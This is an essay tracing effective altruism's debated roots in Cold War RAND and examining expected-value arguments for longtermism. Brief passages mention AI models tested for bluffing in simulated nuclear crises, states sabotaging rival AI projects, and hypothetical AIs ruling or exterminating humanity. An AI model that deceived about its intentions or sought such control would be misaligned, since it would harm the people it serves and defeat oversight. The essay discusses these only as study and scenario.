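About ten effective altruists, most of them working on existential risk, make the claim most plainly in *Doing EA Better*, which they posted in early 2023, anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. They trace "a huge proportion" of EA's intellectual infrastructure to American academic life during the Cold War, when McCarthyists were purging left-wing thinkers from analytic philosophy, McNamara was pushing for quantification throughout the American establishment, and RAND was developing rational choice theory, operations research and game theory. As a sign that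 the connection continues, they note that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, used to work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They conclude that, leaving Silicon Valley's influence aside, effective altruists inherited a philosophy and an economics that had been "intentionally stripped" of the ability to challenge the status quo.

The claimed descent is partly inaccurate. British scientists started operations research before the Cold War, while working on radar in the late 1930s, and von Neumann proved his first major theorem about games in 1928. The case for tracing rational choice theory to RAND is stronger, because the economist Kenneth Arrow began his work on collective decisions there in the summer of 1948.

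The point about philosophy doesn't fit EA well. American universities did dismiss left-wing philosophers. The University of Washington, for example, fired Herbert Phillips in 1949 for belonging to the Communist Party. But the philosophers who shaped EA most directly, Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, learned moral philosophy at Oxford. Iris Murdoch, one of Crary's main sources, was a former Communist who taught philosophy there throughout the 1950s. To connect McCarthyism with EA, a historian would have to show that it changed what people taught and read at Oxford.

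*Doing EA Better* also lists the views that the movement's main institutions expect people to hold. One is that people should assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise those probabilities using Bayes's rule. Another is "military-economic adaptationism", roughly the assumption that states and companies have to adopt any technology that gives their rivals an advantage. The anonymous writers add that a person can try to do the most good without accepting either view.

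Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a longer academic history in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). The book starts with the mathematicians who set out in the 1940s to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents. In Recht's account, they defined rationality in a way that turns every decision into a statistical question about risk, and this definition became the general standard. The book's targets include effective altruists, behavioural economists and some medical regulators.

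Kun agrees with much of Recht's criticism but finds no evidence in the book that the computing pioneers influenced the people who now appeal to rationality to justify their policies. This objection doesn't affect Recht's practical advice, which doesn't depend on what happened at RAND. He would reserve mathematical optimisation for problems with a clear, measurable and stable objective, where the people affected agree that a mathematical answer will do. Preventing deaths from malaria meets the first condition fairly well, while realising humanity's potential doesn't. Whether the people affected agree is a separate question in both cases.

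### Expected value before RAND

People were multiplying values by probabilities long before the Cold War, as Huygens's treatise on games of chance shows. Pascal's wager applied similar reasoning to belief in God. In a 1662 logic textbook, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole extended the idea to ordinary life, writing that people should fear a harm in proportion to its probability as well as its size. Their example was people who were terrified of thunder, though it hardly ever killed anyone.

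Daniel Bernoulli added two ideas that effective altruists still use. In 1738 he argued that a sum of money is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a gambler should average what each possible gain is worth to him, not the sums themselves. For the same reason, effective altruists expect a donation to do more good in a poor country. In 1760 Bernoulli calculated whether people should accept inoculation against smallpox, which then meant infecting them with a usually mild case. He assumed inoculation would kill one person in 200 and found that inoculating everybody would still raise life expectancy at birth by about three years. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert replied that someone might reasonably refuse to risk dying this month in exchange for extra years in old age. They were arguing about whether an average should settle a matter of life and death nearly two centuries before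 RAND was founded.

The moral part of the calculation has an equally long history. Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) tells readers to assess a pleasure or pain by factors including its intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people it affects. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the happiness of future people matters as much as that of people now alive, except that we are less certain how our actions will affect them. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less just because they come later. In a 1926 essay, he had also worked out how to measure a person's beliefs and desires by the bets that person would accept. Most of the ideas in the argument for longtermism, apart from the very large numbers, are already in Sidgwick and Ramsey.

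Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which inspired many of the first effective altruists, contains no probabilities. Singer wrote it in response to the refugee crisis in Bengal, and he argues that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important.

The Cold War did change the standing of these ideas. Von Neumann, who advised RAND, and Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to people who have only their own estimates of the probabilities. Effective altruists who appeal to such axioms rely on this work. Amadae thinks that rational choice theory probably wouldn't have won over economists without the military's early support. If so, the Cold War helps explain why expected utility is now economists'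 standard account of rational choice. But effective altruists could also have learned to reason about expected value from Sidgwick.

### Players who compete and altruists who add

The strategic part of game theory has much less in common with EA. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised its most famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, at RAND in 1950. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union must each decide whether to arm or disarm. Each cell shows the value of the result to the United States, then its value to the Soviet Union.

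| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States gets 5 by arming and 3 by disarming. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. The Soviet Union faces the same payoffs, so each country does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by disarming.

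Now suppose the leaders on both sides are altruists who care equally about everyone. Each of them adds the two numbers in a cell, which gives 6 if both disarm, 5 if only one does and 2 if both arm. Disarming is now better whether the other side disarms (6 against 5) or arms (5 against 2), so the dilemma disappears.

Amadae's description of players competing for their own ends doesn't fit effective altruists. Game theory doesn't require selfishness, since a player's payoffs can include the good of others, but RAND's strategists studied it because they expected conflict. Effective altruists share only the theory's practice of measuring outcomes on a single scale. Crary objects to this practice too, but on the ground that it hides injustice, not that it prepares people for war.

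Altruists can still end up in an arms race if they disagree about the facts. Two AI companies might both want what is best for everyone but race each other because each thinks the future would be safer in its own hands. Their payoffs would differ even though their values were the same. An effective altruist in either company would have reason to study the Cold War strategists' games.

Researchers on AI risk mostly use strategic reasoning of this kind to describe a danger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that states might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. That could be rational for leaders who think defeat is as bad as extinction. But with eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. That is ten times the higher estimates of deaths in the Second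 World War. The paper's picture of competing states owes a great deal to Cold War theory, but it recommends cooperation instead of trying to win, because it holds that everyone is on the same side when it comes to existential risks.

### From the Pentagon to the price of a life

Cost-effectiveness analysis has a stronger connection with RAND. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt the budgeting system that McNamara's economists had introduced at the Pentagon. William Gorham, who had worked at RAND and then for McNamara, took charge of planning at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In 1966 the department's analysts compared programmes by their cost per death prevented, which they estimated at $87 for a campaign to get people to wear seat belts and nearly $23,000 for tuberculosis control. GiveWell publishes the same kind of figure for its charities.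 *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), by the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman, describes how RAND's methods spread through civilian government.

The QALY has similar connections. In 1970 Sol Fanshel and James Bush published a forerunner of it in the journal *Operations Research*. Richard Zeckhauser, who had been one of McNamara's young analysts, helped introduce the term "quality-adjusted life years" in a 1976 article with Donald Shepard. One standard way to set the quality weights comes directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Researchers ask people to imagine being blind for life, and to choose between staying blind and having a treatment that will either restore their sight or kill them at once. If people find the two options equally good when the treatment has a 40% chance of success, a year of blindness counts as 0.4 QALYs.

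Effective altruists took these methods from global health research. Ord's 2013 essay on cost-effectiveness in global health relied on *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work that compares treatments by cost per year of healthy life. GiveWell also used it, and in 2011 found spreadsheet errors in it that had made one kind of deworming look about a hundred times cheaper than it was.

The transmission is documented, with named people at each stage, but RAND was not the only source. In 1936 Congress allowed federal engineers to build flood defences only where the benefits exceeded the costs, "to whomsoever they may accrue". Economists had been developing the theory behind such comparisons since the nineteenth century. The health researchers also had their own reasons for making them, since a ministry that can't afford every treatment has to choose. Crary's history of EA through welfare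 economics overlaps with the Cold War history because Hitch and Enthoven were economists before they were strategists.

The later users also changed the method's purpose. McNamara's analysts looked for the cheapest way to achieve aims the government had already chosen, such as deterring a Soviet attack. Effective altruists compare the aims themselves, so McNamara's analysts are a much better example of instrumental reason.

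### Matheny, Marshall and the money

Jason Matheny is the clearest personal connection between EA and RAND, but his career doesn't show that one came from the other. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile published when he became its president, describes how he turned to public health after reading in a World Bank report that 2.5 million people a year, mostly children, were dying of vaccine-preventable diseases. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had synthesised the polio virus. He began reading about the dangers of biotechnology and wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall invited him to Washington and introduced him to the national security world.

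A veteran of Cold War RAND did influence Matheny, a leading figure in existential risk research. But by then Matheny already cared about preventing deaths on a large scale, and his method came from health economics. His 2007 article on human extinction estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against asteroids.

Matheny told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to reduce the risk of human extinction by ".00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of that size, 10⁻¹⁰ as a probability, would save an expected 0.8 of a life among the eight billion people now alive, a modest goal for the head of a large research organisation. The expected saving rises to a million lives if one uses Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. He may have been half joking, but even as a joke the remark makes sense only to people who reason as longtermists do, and that reasoning was new to RAND.

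Money has since moved in the same direction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA, reports giving RAND $5.5 million for technology policy. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025. Matheny decided how to spend all three gifts. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* cites a Politico report that the total for 2023 was more than $15 million, and that RAND researchers had influenced the requirements in the White House's executive order on AI. RAND's revenue was over $350 million a year at the time, so the gifts made up only about 5% of it. They are good evidence that effective altruists have influenced RAND, but they don't show whether RAND shaped EA in the first place.

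Amadae, a historian, has directed the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since March 2025, according to the university's profile *Sonja Amadae*. If existential-risk research had simply inherited RAND's outlook, one of its best-known institutes would be unlikely to have one of that outlook's sharpest critics as its director.

### RAND's two Cold War games

In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny told the podcaster Jordan Schneider that he once asked Marshall what RAND's most important innovations in method were. Matheny suggested deterrence theory, game theory and rational choice. Marshall instead named war games, because they made officials see that their assumptions were unrealistic.

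In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs their history from the archives. The mathematicians wanted to express politics in numbers for game theory's tables. The social scientists thought this only hid the designers' judgements in the definitions of the variables, so they had players play governments and argue over realistic crises.

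Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs in their opening moves, and the third player, an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison, who was involved, recalled that players felt a crushing responsibility, and that some who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

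The article attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral sense. That is plausible, but the two games also had different rules and players, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of emotion. The episode does show that RAND's own staff were objecting to abstract calculation in the 1950s, for reasons similar to Crary's. The mathematicians' game failed, and MIT and the State Department took up the social scientists' version, but the quantitative approach still came to dominate deterrence theory. Daniel Ellsberg, who also worked at RAND, published a famous set of choices in 1961 in which sensible people break Savage's axioms because they don't know the probabilities.

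Descent from RAND could therefore mean descent from either side of this argument, and people who study AI now use both traditions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which people play out a race to build advanced AI, which is closer to the social scientists' approach than to the mathematicians'. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts AI models in charge of the two sides in simulated nuclear crises and gives them a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from the 44-step ladder that the RAND strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. It also uses an idea from Thomas Schelling, another Cold War strategist, that a threat works only if the other side believes it. The models therefore announce their intentions separately from choosing their actions, so researchers can see whether they bluff.

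### Thinking about mass death

Kahn is the strategist existential risk researchers most often resemble. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he printed a table of what he called tragic but distinguishable postwar states, ranging from 2 million Americans dead and economic recovery in one year to 160 million dead and recovery in a century. Kahn argued that these outcomes differ, and that a government that regards them all as the end of the world won't bother to prevent the worse ones. Many readers were appalled that anyone could write about such things so calmly, and Torres reacted very similarly to Bostrom's phrase "mere ripples".

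But the comparison longtermists rely on came from a moral philosopher, Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also prevent everything people might have achieved in the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. Bostrom quotes this passage in the 2013 paper. Kahn's table, by contrast, stops well short of extinction, and he was mainly interested in how a country would recover.

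Parfit was writing during the Cold War, and so was McMahan, who published an essay on nuclear deterrence and future generations in 1986. But scientists thought about nuclear war too, and Beard and Torres describe a line of worried scientists in their history of existential risk research. Some who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in their 1955 manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences on disarmament. Beard and Torres also go back to novelists such as Mary Shelley, whose *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that leaves one survivor. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, instead traces the fear of extinction through British eugenicists between the wars.

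Existential risk researchers could have learned to think about the end of humanity from any of these people. Influence is easier to establish when a paper names the strategists it borrows from. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists *On Thermonuclear War* in its bibliography and proposes that states deter one another from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper clearly draws on Cold War strategy for its theory of deterrence between rival states, but that is not evidence of where effective altruists learned to add up lives.

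### Kahn as an alternative

The sociologist Steve Fuller would like existential risk researchers to be more like Kahn. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes founded, Fuller compares the researchers' reasoning to Pascal's wager, since in both cases an enormous outcome makes up for a tiny probability. He thinks the researchers overestimate people's power, because people couldn't build something that would kill everyone, and underestimate their ability to recover from their mistakes.

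Kahn asked how people would rebuild after a war that killed perhaps a quarter or half of the world's population, and wanted governments to develop the necessary technology in advance. Fuller prefers this approach because politicians are more likely to agree to it than to disarmament, and because the inventions are useful even if the disaster never comes. His main example is the internet, which he says was built to survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran of RAND did propose a network for that purpose in the early 1960s, but the engineers who built the internet's forerunner for the Pentagon mainly wanted to let researchers share computers.

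The case for Kahn's approach depends on a total catastrophe being impossible, but Fuller gives no argument that it is. Stores of seed and spare parts would help the survivors of a war or a pandemic, but they would be useless if no one survived. Existential risk researchers can also pursue both approaches. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has close ties to effective altruism, studies how people could grow enough food if smoke from a nuclear war blocked out the sun, which is the sort of question Kahn wanted governments to ask.

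## The case for expected-value reasoning, and objections made in its own terms

People who calculate expected values are trying to choose among good uses of money when there isn't enough for all of them, and their critics face the same problem. In 1996 the risk analysts Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 American life-saving measures, from medical screening to pollution controls. They estimated that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving the money to the most cost-effective ones. Those deaths were the unintended result of separate decisions by regulators and hospitals, which each looked reasonable but which no one had compared.

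A foundation that funds an animal sanctuary instead of bed nets has chosen between them, even if no one there did a calculation. Refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the choice, and it can hide the choice from donors and from the people who go without nets. Published estimates can be checked. Crary could object to how Animal Charity Evaluators weighed short-term and long-term effects because the group had explained its reasons on its website. Refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't avoid relying on them either. A government that makes no plans for a pandemic because one is unlikely this year is acting as if the probability were zero.

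This is a strong case for comparing options and being open about the method, but it doesn't show that anyone should rank them by expected value. To show that, defenders usually appeal to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose work RAND's analysts also used.

### What the axioms establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions on a person's preferences among options, some of which are lotteries:

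- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who thinks B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also thinks C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers B to A also prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A, when the rest of the lottery is identical.

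Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if one can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

This proof starts with preferences and derives utilities from them, so it doesn't establish what people should value or require them to value lives in proportion to their number. For example, the donor choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a 1% chance of saving 2,000 could have a utility equal to the square root of the number saved. The sure programme would then have an expected utility of about 3.2, and the gamble about 0.4. The donor would turn down the gamble, even though it saves twice as many lives in expectation,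 and still satisfy every axiom.

Effective altruists can move from maximizing expected utility to maximizing expected lives saved only if they also assume that each extra life saved is worth as much as the last. The expected-utility theorem doesn't include this assumption, though there is a good moral argument for it, since the two-thousandth person has as much to lose as the first. The theorem also doesn't allow anyone to add up utilities across people. For example, two patients might rank three treatments identically and accept the same gambles among them, even though one is in agony and the other is mildly uncomfortable.

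The axioms are open to dispute. Transitivity has the best defence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with the original option and less money. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10 seem to violate continuity, but they will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Many people's choices violate independence in a famous case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater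 than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utilities fit both choices, yet many people who understand this still don't think they have made a mistake.

Completeness matters most for the dispute with Crary. The encyclopedia's example is whether anyone has to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If "preferring" an option just means choosing it, completeness is guaranteed, because people always do something. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and a person can choose without making that judgement. So having to choose doesn't show that the options fall on a single scale.

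### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried accepted the extra premise about value without any limit. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), an interview from ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a follower of Bentham should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and felt strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

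| Rounds played | Earths if every round is won | Chance of winning every round | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times the stake, and the chance of having lost everything is about 99.9%. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the new Earth would be additional, and wondered how anyone could know the odds. He never quite said he would play, but he defended continuing to play. When Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world out of existence, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

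If the stake were money, Bernoulli's point that each extra dollar is worth less than the last would explain why nobody should play this way. A gambler who valued money as Bernoulli proposed would never bet all of it, and at these odds would bet 2% of it each round. But it is much harder to say that the people on a second Earth matter less because the first one exists.

Another difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Stopping after eleven rounds has a higher expected value than stopping after ten, stopping after twelve has a higher one still, and so on, so there is no best time to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, so choosing the option with the higher expected value at every step amounts to following the worst plan available.

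The judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth", according to a court reporter quoted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024). New Humanist treats his downfall as a lesson in the pitfalls of expected value. But his answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of why he misused customers' money. The judge also said that the funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use, which would have been true even if his investments had been 99% certain to pay off.

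### From bed nets to 10²⁴ lives

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful argument that expected value favours the far future. Its thesis, strong longtermism about value, concerns the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money. The claim is that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in roughly the next hundred years.

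They take bed nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100, as an approximate upper limit on what money can do in the near term. They then estimate what $100 might achieve for the far future if the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴ (their main estimate), 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴. The last figure assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, with no space settlements or digital minds.

| Use of the money | Lives per $100 if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
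|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking asteroids, 1996 to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate, in the right-hand column, the early asteroid survey does better than bed nets, but nobody can fund it again. Of the three projects still open to donors, only AI safety does better than bed nets, so on this estimate the argument depends on AI alone.

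Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their figures for AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1 to 10% that surveyed experts tend to give, and that a billion dollars would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Even their cautious estimate of the benefit could be 4,000 times too high and still match the estimate for bed nets. They add that even if no current project beats bed nets, research might find one that does, so a sceptic has to be nearly certain that nobody will ever discover a good way to affect the far future.

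The main estimate, however, depends on very large futures that may never happen, because the largest scenario contributes almost all of the total in a sum like this. A 0.01% credence that people will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself.

### Very small chances of very large gains

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but almost everyone who took it would save no one and let a thousand people die. Decision theorists call the view that such gambles can always be worth taking "fanaticism". Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good for which a chance at that probability is better than getting the smaller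 good for certain.

Expected-value reasoning can favor a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives over saving a thousand for certain. Most people find this absurd, but rejecting it also has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose someone who can save a thousand lives for certain is offered a trade: ten times as many lives, with a chance of success 1% smaller than before. The trade looks excellent, and so does the next one on the same terms. After about 2,750 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. To avoid ending up there, a person has to give up transitivity or refuse one of the trades. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who devised an argument of this kind, call refusing a trade "timidity". It means that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower chance of saving them.

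Timidity also has odd consequences. If each extra life adds less value as the number of lives grows, whether we should take a gamble today may depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt.

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They also reply that the probabilities aren't small enough to worry about. On their figures, a society that spends a billion dollars on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear helmets and seat belts against smaller risks. This reply works for governments and large foundations. But a donor who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that hardly any ordinary precautions address probabilities that small.

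Donors who ignore all chances below, say, one in a billion can together pass up something they might all think worthwhile. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000, they would raise a billion dollars, but if each ignores the tiny chance that their own gift will make a difference, none of them gives. Kowalczyk limits his defence of fanaticism to rescues, and suggests that people may often be right to resist fanatical conclusions even if fanaticism is true.

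### A risk-averse case for extinction

Pettigrew defended charity comparison against Crary's co-contributors, but he doubts that people are morally required to maximise expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts for the sake of argument that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. That settles the ends, he says, but not how to pursue them under uncertainty. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

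R(p) × u(better outcome) + (1 − R(p)) × u(worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p¹·⁵, a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 units of happiness and a 50% chance of none is worth about as much as a guaranteed 35 units. This attitude is cautious, but not unusually so, and people who have it can also make the choices that Allais described.

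Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. He supposes that, without either charity, there is a one in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future and a one in ten million chance of an equally long future of misery, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small oligarchy. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is far better, since the good future is a hundred times as probable as the bad one.

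A cautious donor should instead give to the Quiet End Foundation. With R(p) = p¹·⁵, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about one in seven million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to donors who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of a group of eight climbers, all roped together, has to decide whether to go on, and knows that three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who take risks for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Many future people will presumably be cautious too. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to reject the longtermist's account of value instead, and takes no side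 himself.

Greaves and MacAskill wrote that caution strengthens the case for longtermism, since their projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. People who disagree with them have a different worst outcome in mind. A cautious person who thinks extinction is the worst outcome will do more to prevent it, but one who thinks a billion years of misery would be worse may see extinction as a way to avoid that risk.

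Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply to each part of the argument. They accept that many people will share Pettigrew's intuition about the climbers, but think a duty not to expose others to significant risks of harm without their consent would explain it more naturally. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They don't claim that the duty exists, only that the intuition gives little support to Pettigrew's principle. They also point out that present choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple's child will grow up adventurous in the city and timid in the suburbs, and the child's prospects for happiness are slightly worse in the city but otherwise the same. If the parents judge each place by the attitude to risk the child would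 have there, the gamble of living looks better in the city, so they should choose the city despite its slightly worse prospects.

Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. They add that extinction by consent is hardly possible, and that realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war or reckless AI development, would also make a miserable future more likely. This defeats the recommendation to fund extinction but doesn't restore the case for simply preventing it, because a cautious donor still has to ask what kind of future would follow. Pettigrew finds that if both charities also improve whatever future there is, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice for his moderately cautious donor, though more cautious donors can still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

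Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), which presents an earlier version of the argument, suggests that the good and bad effects of safety research might cancel out, a concern even for donors who aren't cautious. Virologists sometimes engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them, and the viruses may escape. Safety research may also give people ideas for doing harm.

### How long the future is likely to last

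David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes longtermists' estimates rather than expected-value reasoning itself. In "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk," he argues that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they confuse risk in one century with risk over the whole future.

Bostrom reached his figure of a hundred million lives by assuming a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction and a future of a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries at a constant level of risk, that risk would have to be below about one in 500,000 per century. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, making only this century slightly safer does almost nothing for humanity's chances of surviving a billion years.

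Thorstad also calculates the value of reducing risk in a simple model where every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. If the risk is one in six per century, a civilisation that survives this century can expect six centuries' worth of value, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by one in twelve, which is worth half a century. If the risk is one in 600, survival is worth 600 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one in 1,200, so the gain is again half a century. In this model, halving a higher risk is no more valuable than halving a lower one, because the larger increase in the chance of survival is offset by a shorter expected future. Longtermists, however, often cite high estimates of risk to show how urgent their work is.

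With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of one in six, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety give about 0.06 lives per $100, instead of the trillion in the earlier table. That is still more than bed nets save, but only a little over twice as many. A donor might reasonably fund AI safety on those figures without believing that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the near future.

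Thorstad's other two corrections concern background risk and population. People saved from a pandemic may still die in a war, so an estimate for one danger has to account for the others. Longtermists tend to assume that the human population will be as large as its environment allows, although birth rates fall as countries get richer. Greaves and MacAskill mention this possibility in a footnote.

Longtermists usually reply that the present is a "time of perils", in which people have dangerous technology but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through it, the risk could fall and stay low. Thorstad thinks the fall would have to be fast and very large, and doubts the reasons for expecting it. But even an unlikely fall can greatly increase the expected value of the future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century for good. Survivors could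 then last a million centuries, so the 1% chance alone adds 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

This reply rescues much of the longtermists' case, and a 1% credence is hardly fanatical. As the credence gets smaller and the imagined future longer, though, the argument again depends on tiny chances of enormous gains. Thorstad's corrections therefore show how much strong longtermism depends on a forecast about the safety of future centuries, for which there is no track record, though they don't refute the view by themselves.

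### Whether a life that never begins is a loss

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, questions a different input. In "The New Moral Mathematics", a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future* for *Boston Review*, he points out that the great importance longtermists place on preventing extinction depends on rejecting the intuition of neutrality, which holds that it is neither better nor worse for an extra happy person to exist. If that intuition is right, the absence of trillions of future people does not make extinction worse.

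MacAskill argues against neutrality with a case like this one. A woman can conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who won't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two choices must be equally good, but waiting is clearly better. Setiya isn't persuaded. A defender of neutrality can say that having a child and not having one are hard to compare rather than equal. A person may find a career in music neither better nor worse than one in law, and still feel that way after the law firm raises its offer slightly. This answer gives up completeness, so anyone who accepts all four axioms can't use it.

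Greaves and MacAskill have a reply that doesn't depend on neutrality. An AI, or a dictator with AI police, might rule an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people would exist either way, and it surely matters whether their lives are good. The reply covers many AI catastrophes but not all. If an AI system killed everyone and created no conscious minds, the loss would again consist largely of lives that never began.

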